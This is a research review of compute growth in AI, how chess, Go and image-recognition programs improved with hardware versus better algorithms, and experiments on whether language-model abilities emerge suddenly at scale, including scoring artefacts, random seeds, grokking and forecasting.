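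Money may run short before either of them. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June it projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth in spending would then depend on savings, borrowing or new investors. If spending stopped rising, better chips would still increase the computing power sold each year, but by 1.49-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

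These limits have so far affected frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, less because they use only part of the world's stock of AI chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably had over a million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together they used about 20% to 30% of the chips then running. According to Epoch AI, the total was probably still below half with the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, though its estimates for those two are very uncertain. The remaining chips do other work, such as choosing advertisements and posts, running smaller companies' models, and generating images.

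Developers can therefore increase their computing power faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year up to 2025, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

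After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about a trillion dollars. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute is likely to slow within a few years.

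## Old algorithms on faster computers: what history shows

Programs from the decades before large language models offer a test of whether known algorithms become more capable with more computing power, which counting chips cannot show. Many of these programs still run, and researchers recorded what others did and on which machines. If more computing power is sufficient, an old method on a fast enough computer should do what otherwise only newer methods have done.

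### Moravec's argument and Hanson's questions

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argues that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. His main evidence is the slow progress between 1960 and 1990, when computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, because budgets fell as fast as prices. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he says that AI researchers worked on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After that, their machines could hardly get cheaper, so they got faster instead, passing 100 MIPS by 1997. By then, programs were reading text, recognising speech and driving cars across the country.

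Moravec also listed what vision programs could do at each speed. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS a patch of grey and at 100 MIPS a road. He expected robots to need 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter, but programs could already do it at 10 MIPS in about an hour. Faster hardware would make such a program quick enough for a robot to use, without giving it a new ability. In other cases the software changed too. Programs that read printed characters on 10 MIPS computers used hand-designed detectors, while those on 100 MIPS computers learned new typefaces from examples.

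In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) asked whether AI progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one available. If it depended on the typical researcher's, the field could speed up by firing most of its members and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the fastest, Moravec had to show that no AI researcher had used a supercomputer before 1990. Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because computing power seemed to limit them. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to be limited by the knowledge available to a program, which a faster machine might not improve.

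Moravec replied that AI groups could not afford supercomputers and got little from the unusual ones they were given. In 1992 he tried a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the speed of the workstation on his desk. He answered the point about firing people with a simple model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each and computing power per dollar doubles every year. In year 20, they each reach the 100 million MIPS he thought necessary for human-level AI. If only ten researchers share the same budget, each gets a hundred times as much hardware and reaches that level in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

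That answer implies that progress also depends on how many people are trying things. Hanson pointed out that if adding researchers had no drawbacks, the best plan would be to stop work and hire millions of them when the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec maintained that computing power determined the pace of progress under current conditions, though he accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few people suddenly got enormous machines. He said less about knowledge. He agreed that programs would need terabytes of it and hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for the experiments and data gathering.

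In the same commentary, Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, gives a counterexample. Japan's Fifth Generation project had also emphasised speed, which it measured in logical inferences per second, but Duch thought little came of it.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known later statement of the general idea. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton argued that building human knowledge into a program helps at first but then holds it back, and that such programs are overtaken by general methods that can use more computation, namely search and learning. This is weaker than claiming that known methods need only more computation, because general methods could win in the long run even if today's versions are not good enough. His examples (chess, Go, speech and vision) are also successes chosen in hindsight, and he does not look for general methods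 that failed to improve with more computation.

### Chess

Chess allows the cleanest test because ratings go back decades and old and new programs can still play each other. A traditional chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Each extra move it looks ahead multiplies the work by the same factor. If each player had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead (counting both players' moves) would mean scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean a million.

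Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect this share of the points in a match:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the late 1970s the engineer Ken Thompson had versions of his chess machine Belle play each other. The version that looked three moves ahead scored only four of twenty points against the one that looked four ahead. He estimated that doubling the speed added about 100 Elo points, and found that the gain shrank above a rating of 2000. The team behind IBM's Deep Blue later planned on gaining 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed. Their machine examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

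Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found a gain of 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Under the Elo formula, a program with 242 extra points would score about 80% against the same program with a tenth of the computing power. The best programs gained about 38 points a year on average. At that rate, a program would take about 21 years to gain the 800 points needed to raise its expected score against the world champion from 9% to 91%. The champion's defeat was a single event that followed years of gradual improvement.

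These figures combine the effects of faster computers and better programs. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, separated the two by limiting Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs, to the number of positions an older computer could have searched in the same time. It still played at Kasparov's level with 68 MIPS, about the speed of a desktop PC from 1994. With modern software, a home computer could have matched the champion three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him. Hippke estimates that better software reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

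This result undermines one of Moravec's arguments. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took this as support for his estimate. But if 68 MIPS is enough to play at that level, the same reasoning would put the whole brain at about 2,000 MIPS, or 2×10^9 instructions per second. The first program to succeed at a task can use far more computing power than the task requires.

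However, Christiano (2021) points out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that developers produce some of a modern program's chess knowledge by having large computers play or analyse huge numbers of games. That would not have been feasible in 1994, so the 68 MIPS figure covers running the program but not creating it.

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran the opposite experiment, testing an old program on a modern computer. Rebel 6.0, a leading program of the 1990s, played 1,000 games against a recent version of Stockfish and lost them all. The faster hardware did not bring Rebel close to Stockfish's strength, but the size of the gap can't be measured from these games because Rebel lost every one.

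Hippke compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess program Stockfish. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. Over the same period, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast. Hippke concludes that hardware explains 30% to 50% of the progress and software the rest, but he compares the gain from faster hardware with a rating gap measured on equal hardware, which reflects only the software improvement. It is simpler to count doublings of computing power, with the new processor worth three and the new software five. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, so the split might differ in slower ones.

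In chess, more computing power alone is enough to make up for an older algorithm, at least over short periods. The 2013 program reached the 2021 program's level with 32 times the computing power.

### Go, weather and other fields

Thompson and colleagues did the same analysis for four other fields. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose roughly in a straight line:

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power accounts for | Data points |
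|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting the shape of proteins | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| Finding oil at sea (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

Weather forecasting shows why more computing power brings such small returns. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height leaves eight times as many blocks to calculate. America's national forecasters increased their computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Their average error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

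The evidence for the last two rows of the table is weak. The protein result is based on five systems, including two versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which also introduced new methods. The oil result covers one company and depends on the assumption that drilling would otherwise have become harder by 14 percentage points a year.

A more general problem is that software improved in the same decades as hardware, so a correlation between computing power and performance partly reflects the work of programmers. Thompson and colleagues say that their figures implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. They argue that computing power does cause the gains, because engineers in these fields test whether longer calculations give better results before they buy bigger machines. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they do not show how much of the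 gain it caused. Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in their chess data, but in Hippke's comparison of two Stockfish versions it contributed only three doublings out of eight.

Go depended more on new ideas. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. Ten years later DeepMind's AlphaGo combined it with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. A commenter on Christiano's post says that KataGo, a neural-network program, plays at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core with almost no search, while older programs cannot reach that level even on large computing clusters. If this is right, no amount of hardware that people could actually provide would have made the old programs that strong. The commenter still credits hardware with most of the improvement, because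 it made training such networks practical.

### Image recognition

Before language models, the strongest case that more computing power is sufficient was AlexNet, a neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. The right label was missing from its five guesses for about 15% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Its main methods were decades old. *Deep Learning* (Finn and Anari, 2020) dates convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, to 1980. Backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to find how to adjust each weight, became popular in 1986. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues combined the two in a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes.

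AlexNet applied this combination to 1.2 million labelled photographs and trained about 60 million parameters on two graphics processors. It also used newer techniques, including dropout and ReLU. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it cannot rely too much on any one of them, and ReLU is a simpler formula for each unit's output.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network to see how much 33 years of progress would improve it. The original had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Those images seem to be lost, so he used similar ones from a later collection. Training took three days on a workstation of the time and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, about 3,000 times as fast.

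| Version of the network | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 |
| With a modern way of measuring error | 87 |
| And a modern method for adjusting weights | 72 |
| And shifted copies of the training images | 43 |
| And dropout and ReLU | 32 |
| Karpathy's copy with seven times as many images | 54 |
| All the modern methods and seven times as many images | 24 |

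Speed alone would have changed very little. The laptop trained the network faster, but the network made about as many mistakes, and training the 1989 design for longer did not help much. Modern methods removed about 60% of the mistakes without making the network larger. They required almost four times as much training, which would have taken about 12 days on the 1989 workstation. So the workstation could have produced the better network if anyone had known how, though finding the right methods would have taken many such runs.

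The workstation that trained the 1989 network was far too slow to train AlexNet. The 1989 network needed about 64,000 multiply-and-add steps per image, or roughly 400,000 FLOP including learning, and processed 167,693 images during training. Training took three days, so the workstation ran at about 250,000 FLOP/s. Training AlexNet took around 5×10^17 FLOP, which would have taken the workstation about 60,000 years. Better code could have shortened that, but not nearly enough. Known methods needed only modest additions to recognise photographs, but they also needed hardware and data that did not exist in the 1980s.

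Karpathy soon ran out of ways to improve the small network and concluded that further gains would have to come mainly from a larger one, which would need a bigger computer. Some important later inventions, such as extra connections that let signals skip layers, help mostly in networks far larger than anyone could train in 1989.

### Algorithms chosen for the hardware of their day

Researchers keep the algorithms that work well on the machines they have, so the effects of hardware and software are hard to separate. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, writes that the available hardware and software tools have greatly influenced neural-network research. Christiano divides progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed measuring the last of these with two matches between an old program and a new one. A match on an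 old computer shows how much the software has improved at the old task. A match on a new computer shows that improvement plus the new program's better fit to modern machines.

Hippke found signs of such a fit between algorithms and hardware. Neural-network chess programs can beat traditional ones on modern hardware, but on a slow PC from the 1990s, the neural program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing power as the traditional program Stockfish 8 to play equally well. A programmer who tried both in the 1990s would have had good reason to drop the neural network.

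Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured software progress by counting the FLOP needed to train later image classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the images, and each pass took half as much arithmetic. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, would have cut the cost of training 11-fold over the same period.

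The exact figure depends on details such as when training stopped. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. More importantly, the figure, like any measure of effective compute, leaves out results the old method could never have reached. Hernandez and Brown think new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than efficiency.

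They also estimate that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute grew 300,000-fold, and better algorithms contributed the remaining factor of 25. About four-fifths of the doublings in effective compute came from using more hardware.

An efficiency gain measured at one scale may not hold at another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate put the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. When they combined the main inventions of that period in a small model, the gain was only about eightfold.

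They explain most of the difference by a change in the basic design. Older language models often used the LSTM, a network from 1997 that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can look back directly at every earlier word. For both designs, the avoidable part of the pretraining loss falls with training compute *C* roughly as:

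A × C^(−α)

The exponent α is larger for the Transformer, so its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives a factor of roughly 350. Balancing model size and data better contributed a further factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. The other improvements in the analysis together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,400, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

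The large numbers are extrapolations. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the exponent grows large over several orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Even so, the direction of the result bears on whether more compute is enough. The old design kept improving with more compute but fell further behind the new one, so matching the new design would have taken more and more extra compute.

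The finding suggests another reason for the pattern Moravec saw. If the best inventions look unimpressive in small experiments, researchers need large computers to discover them as well as to use them. The speed of AI progress could then depend on hardware even if progress required new algorithms.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured each one by how many years of normal progress it skipped. Suppose a record stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year. If it reached 800 five years later, that would be a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

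One study examined 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. Twelve of them, or 32%, contained at least one clear jump equal to a hundred years or more of progress at the earlier rate. The true share for technology in general is probably lower, because the study focused on trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this size. Chess programs made no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. Neither did the image-recognition program AlexNet, though the ImageNet contest had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

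Casual judgement tends to find more big jumps than measurement does. A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities* compares the survey with a second list of technologies. Of the eight technologies that appear in both, the second list marks seven as plausible big jumps, while AI Impacts' measurements confirmed three.

The survey covers only trends that were already under way. AI Impacts treats the first appearance of an ability separately, since any measure that starts at zero must rise above zero at some point. Emergent abilities are closer to first appearances, so the low rate of jumps in the survey is only weak evidence against them or the threshold hypothesis.

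*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how steady progress can cause a jump. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Rockets made a similar jump in 1957, when they became able to reach another continent. Some jumps result from a physical threshold. Nuclear weapons, for example, need a critical mass of material to sustain a chain reaction.

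Grace notes that someone who followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the second of these leaps. They would have known how far a rocket had to fly. For most mental tasks, however, nobody knew beforehand how much computing power a program would need.

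## Controlled experiments on sudden abilities in scaled models

Past progress in AI came from both more computing power and better algorithms. Researchers can separate their effects by training a series of language models with the same method, varying only model size or the amount of training text, and giving every model the same tests. These experiments are the most direct check on sharpness, the claim that performance on a task jumps at a certain scale.

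### What a scaling law predicts

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as models grow, and a scaling law is a formula for that fall. For models trained on the same amount of text, it has this form:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ ÷ N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. Researchers fit L∞, N₀ and α to models they have already trained. If α is 0.1, a tenfold increase in parameters removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss, whatever the model's original size. The formula contains no threshold. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

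The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of 11%, and a loss of 2.0 to 13.5%. Before paying to train a larger model, a developer can use a scaling law to forecast how well it will predict text on average.

The average loss is a poor guide to performance on any one task. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the training text is the answer to a sum. If a model went from giving those tokens a 1% probability to giving them 100%, its loss on them would fall from 4.6 to zero, but its average loss would fall by only 0.00005. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) adds that when a test question resembles nothing in the training text, success may depend on other things, such as the model's size.

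### The abilities that appeared at scale

Wei and colleagues collected published cases in which small models did no better than chance at a task while larger models of the same family did much better. In many of the tests, the prompt included a few solved examples, but the model received no further training. They argued that nobody could have predicted these emergent abilities by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

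| Task | Model that first succeeded | Its training FLOP | FLOP of the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9×10^19 | 3.2×10^19 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3×10^22 | 2.5×10^21 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3×10^22 | 1.2×10^22 |
| Solving maths word problems by reasoning in steps | LaMDA | 1.3×10^23 | 2.3×10^22 |
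| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1×10^23 | 2.3×10^22 |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1×10^23 | 2.3×10^22 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 5.0×10^23 | 1.3×10^22 |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5×10^24 | 2.9×10^23 |

All these models are small by current standards. PaLM, the largest, was trained with about 1/200 of the compute that xAI later used for Grok 4.

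Many of the jumps may be less sharp than they look. The two largest versions of GPT-3 differ almost 14-fold in compute, so performance on four-digit addition could have risen gradually between them. Three-digit addition is a better example of a sudden jump, because the models on either side of it differ only twofold.

Results on the Word in Context task are good evidence for sufficiency, the claim that known algorithms are enough at scale. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the task, and its developers suggested that the cause might be its design, in which the model reads text in only one direction. Google then trained PaLM with the same basic design and about eight times the compute, and PaLM succeeded.

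Factors other than scale also mattered. On 14 tasks, a mid-sized version of PaLM beat chance, while larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA that had used more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. On a test of simple arithmetic, LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before its score rose. A figure such as 2.3×10^22 FLOP therefore applies only to addition by one family of models.

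Wei and colleagues also looked at six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests written by many researchers. For each task, they measured the loss on the correct answers. The loss was already falling among models whose scores were still close to chance, so these models were improving in a way the scores did not show.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has an answer ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it gets the whole answer right is *p* multiplied by itself ten times:

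| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as models scale up. If researchers count only perfect answers, however, the score stays near zero until the model gets about 70% of tokens right, then rises steeply. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model with a true success rate of one in a thousand will probably get every question wrong on a 200-question test, so the ability will seem entirely absent.

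Schaeffer and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions, which showed that even the smallest model was sometimes completely right.

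"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench using a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. More than 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two ways of scoring. Exact string match requires a perfect answer, and multiple choice grade gives full marks if the model puts the most probability on the right option and nothing otherwise. BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, so if the models had suddenly changed, the jumps should have appeared under other scores too.

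Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. Some networks learned to compress small photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Other networks classified handwritten characters. Their accuracy improved gradually, but it jumped when the experimenters gave credit only for getting several characters right in a row.

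These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. They could not test several of the models in the debate because the owners kept them private.

Their formula also limits how much scoring can explain. For the chance of a perfect answer to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss per token has to fall about 22-fold, however long the answer is. If that loss fell with the square root of model size, the model would need about 480 times as many parameters. The same rise between two models that differ only twofold in size would need another explanation. Under the same assumption, an answer ten times as long would need a model 100 times as large to reach the same success rate.

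### Why the debate continued

The objection to counting only perfect answers is weaker when people need perfect answers. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For people who depend on such tasks, the rise from 3% to 35% in the table is a real change in what the model can do. The underlying smooth curve is still useful to forecasters, who can measure it in small models and calculate when perfect answers should become common.

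Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that some scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had already given models partial credit on three tasks and still found jumps. However, they used scores such as BLEU, which compares sequences of up to four words with a reference answer and gives zero if no four-word sequence matches. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU can turn a small improvement in accuracy per token into a steep rise in the score.

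Du and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that sudden abilities are not just an effect of how tests are scored. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them after every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. On all 12 tests, models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

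On eight tests, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. A small model could also reach that loss if it was trained on more text, so the threshold depended on loss rather than model size.

For the two exams among the four tests, Du and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but that did not mean the models knew any answers. With four options, a model that is always certain of a random option averages 1.5, while one that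 gives each option 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident in its guesses.

The finding supports a threshold more than a jump, because scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. The evidence is also narrower than four tests suggest, because two are school and professional exams, one in English and one in Chinese, and the other two are the same set of maths word problems in both languages. Du and colleagues did not report a continuous score for the maths problems, which require an exact answer, so the scoring method may still explain part of that result. The value 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

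### When the outcome depends on chance

Most of these comparisons use one model of each size. But training starts from random weights and presents the text in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many models that differed only in their seeds and found that some of the jumps in ability came from chance.

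In the main experiment, researchers trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size. At many sizes, some models mostly succeeded, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

A researcher who trained only one model per size could easily mistake this for a fixed threshold. Suppose that 10% of models succeed at the smallest size, 40% at the next and 80% at the largest. The most likely result is two failures followed by a success, which would suggest that the ability requires the largest size even though some smaller models have it.

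The two humps remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. The experiments also revealed a real minimum size. No model with fewer than three layers did well on the longer sums, and successful models appeared suddenly at three. But most models succeeded only well above this minimum, so the visible jump did not reliably show where the minimum was.

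Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, and replaced part of its final layers with random numbers. They made 80 such copies and retrained each on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored about as well as guessing or better. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, every copy reached that level at 10%.

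Random guessing would give 25% on this exam, so a score near zero means that a copy did not produce valid answers. Much of the jump therefore came from learning the format of multiple-choice questions, not the subjects in the exam. Learning the format could be another explanation for the thresholds that Du and colleagues found for exams, though reading-comprehension tests in a similar format showed no threshold in their experiments.

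Chance also affected which rule a model learned. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Most of the six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences where the two rules gave different answers, but some learned the wrong rule and scored zero. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently.

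### Sudden learning during training

A network can also improve suddenly without growing. The best-known example is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. The networks soon memorised the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, they abruptly began to solve new examples.

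Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, relate grokking to phase transitions, such as the change from water to vapour, in which smooth forces between molecules produce a sudden change in density. They cite a theoretical model of a two-layer network in which memorising and generalising are competing stable states. As training continues, generalising becomes more stable than memorising, and the network switches to it.

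They looked for a similar change in ordinary text. Their network had 3.6 million parameters and learned to write one character at a time from about a million characters of Shakespeare. For about the first 200 passes through the text, it produced mostly single letters and fragments. Between about 230 and 250 passes, several statistics of its output began to change together. The number of different non-words peaked and then collapsed, real words started to appear at more regular intervals, and their average length rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The loss fell smoothly throughout, and all five seeds gave the same pattern.

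Hong and Hong's measures only partly escape the scoring problem. They argue that the measures escape it because they are continuous, but they count a string as a real word only if every letter is right, which is the same all-or-nothing rule on a smaller scale. The number of different real words also kept accelerating until about pass 400, so the change took a substantial part of the training.

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that the debate uses the word "emergence" too loosely. Their paper, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), is cited in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). In the science of complex systems, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description of the whole that leaves out most of the parts. Temperature and pressure, for example, describe a gas without tracking its molecules. To establish emergence in this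 sense, researchers would need more than a surprising test score. They would have to look inside the network and show that it had reorganised itself.

### Skills learned in separate pieces

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the inner workings of Pythia, a public set of language models with copies saved throughout training. They tested ten versions, trained with different random seeds, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model read the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all 20 models of the two largest sizes did. The point in training at which models learned the task varied randomly between seeds, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

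The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model. Some of the model's attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that select which earlier tokens to use, changed at the same time. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one linked each token to the token before it, and another picked out the token to copy.

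To test whether this caused the jump, the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it. The earlier model then recovered most of the gain without further training, so it had already learned nearly everything the task needed except those attention patterns.

A simpler experiment suggests why such patterns appear suddenly. A small Transformer received 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more. Each new bit depended on whether the number of ones among three particular earlier bits was odd or even. Knowing two of the three doesn't help, because the third can always reverse the answer, so the loss stays flat until the network finds all three. The total loss fell in sharp steps, each when the network learned the rule for one new bit. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned smoothly and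 almost at once.

These results fit a 2023 hypothesis by Eric Michaud and colleagues that a language model learns many separate skills, which they called quanta, and that larger models have room for more of them. The model may learn each skill abruptly, but its average loss looks smooth because it combines many small drops that happen at different times. A model cannot do a task that needs several skills until it has learned all of them.

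The hypothesis predicts that if a model lacks only one piece of an ability, supplying that piece should make the whole ability appear early. Scoring effects alone do not predict this. The copied attention patterns had this effect. Zhao and colleagues cite a related result by Charlie Snell and colleagues, who found that some abilities appeared in smaller models after extra training on the task itself. Neither result shows that most of what large models do is made of such pieces. The Pythia tasks were simple, and Baherwani and colleagues based their main analysis on single examples.

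On the 16-bit task, MLP-Mixer, a network that combines tokens without attention, learned the correct pattern about ten times as well as a Transformer. The researchers saw this on only one artificial task, but it suggests that changing the algorithm could greatly shift some of the thresholds at which abilities appear.

### Predicting a jump in advance

If a sudden ability depends on components that form earlier, those components could be used to predict it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a sequence by finding where it occurred before and copying what came next. Induction needs an attention head that links each token to the previous one, so Howe used the appearance of that head to forecast when induction would follow.

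Howe trained 30 two-layer Transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the induction head appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the training. The models developed the head in nearly the same order as they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). A forecast based on the training loss ranked the models just as well but came only 50 steps ahead, when the jump was already under way.

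To check for false alarms, Howe trained 15 further models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on text without any repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few. None triggered the warning. Howe then held the rule fixed and used it to forecast, for each of a set of new models, a window of 300 steps in which induction would appear. Induction appeared within the forecast window in 10 out of 10 wider models and in 9 out of 10 models trained on a different artificial language.

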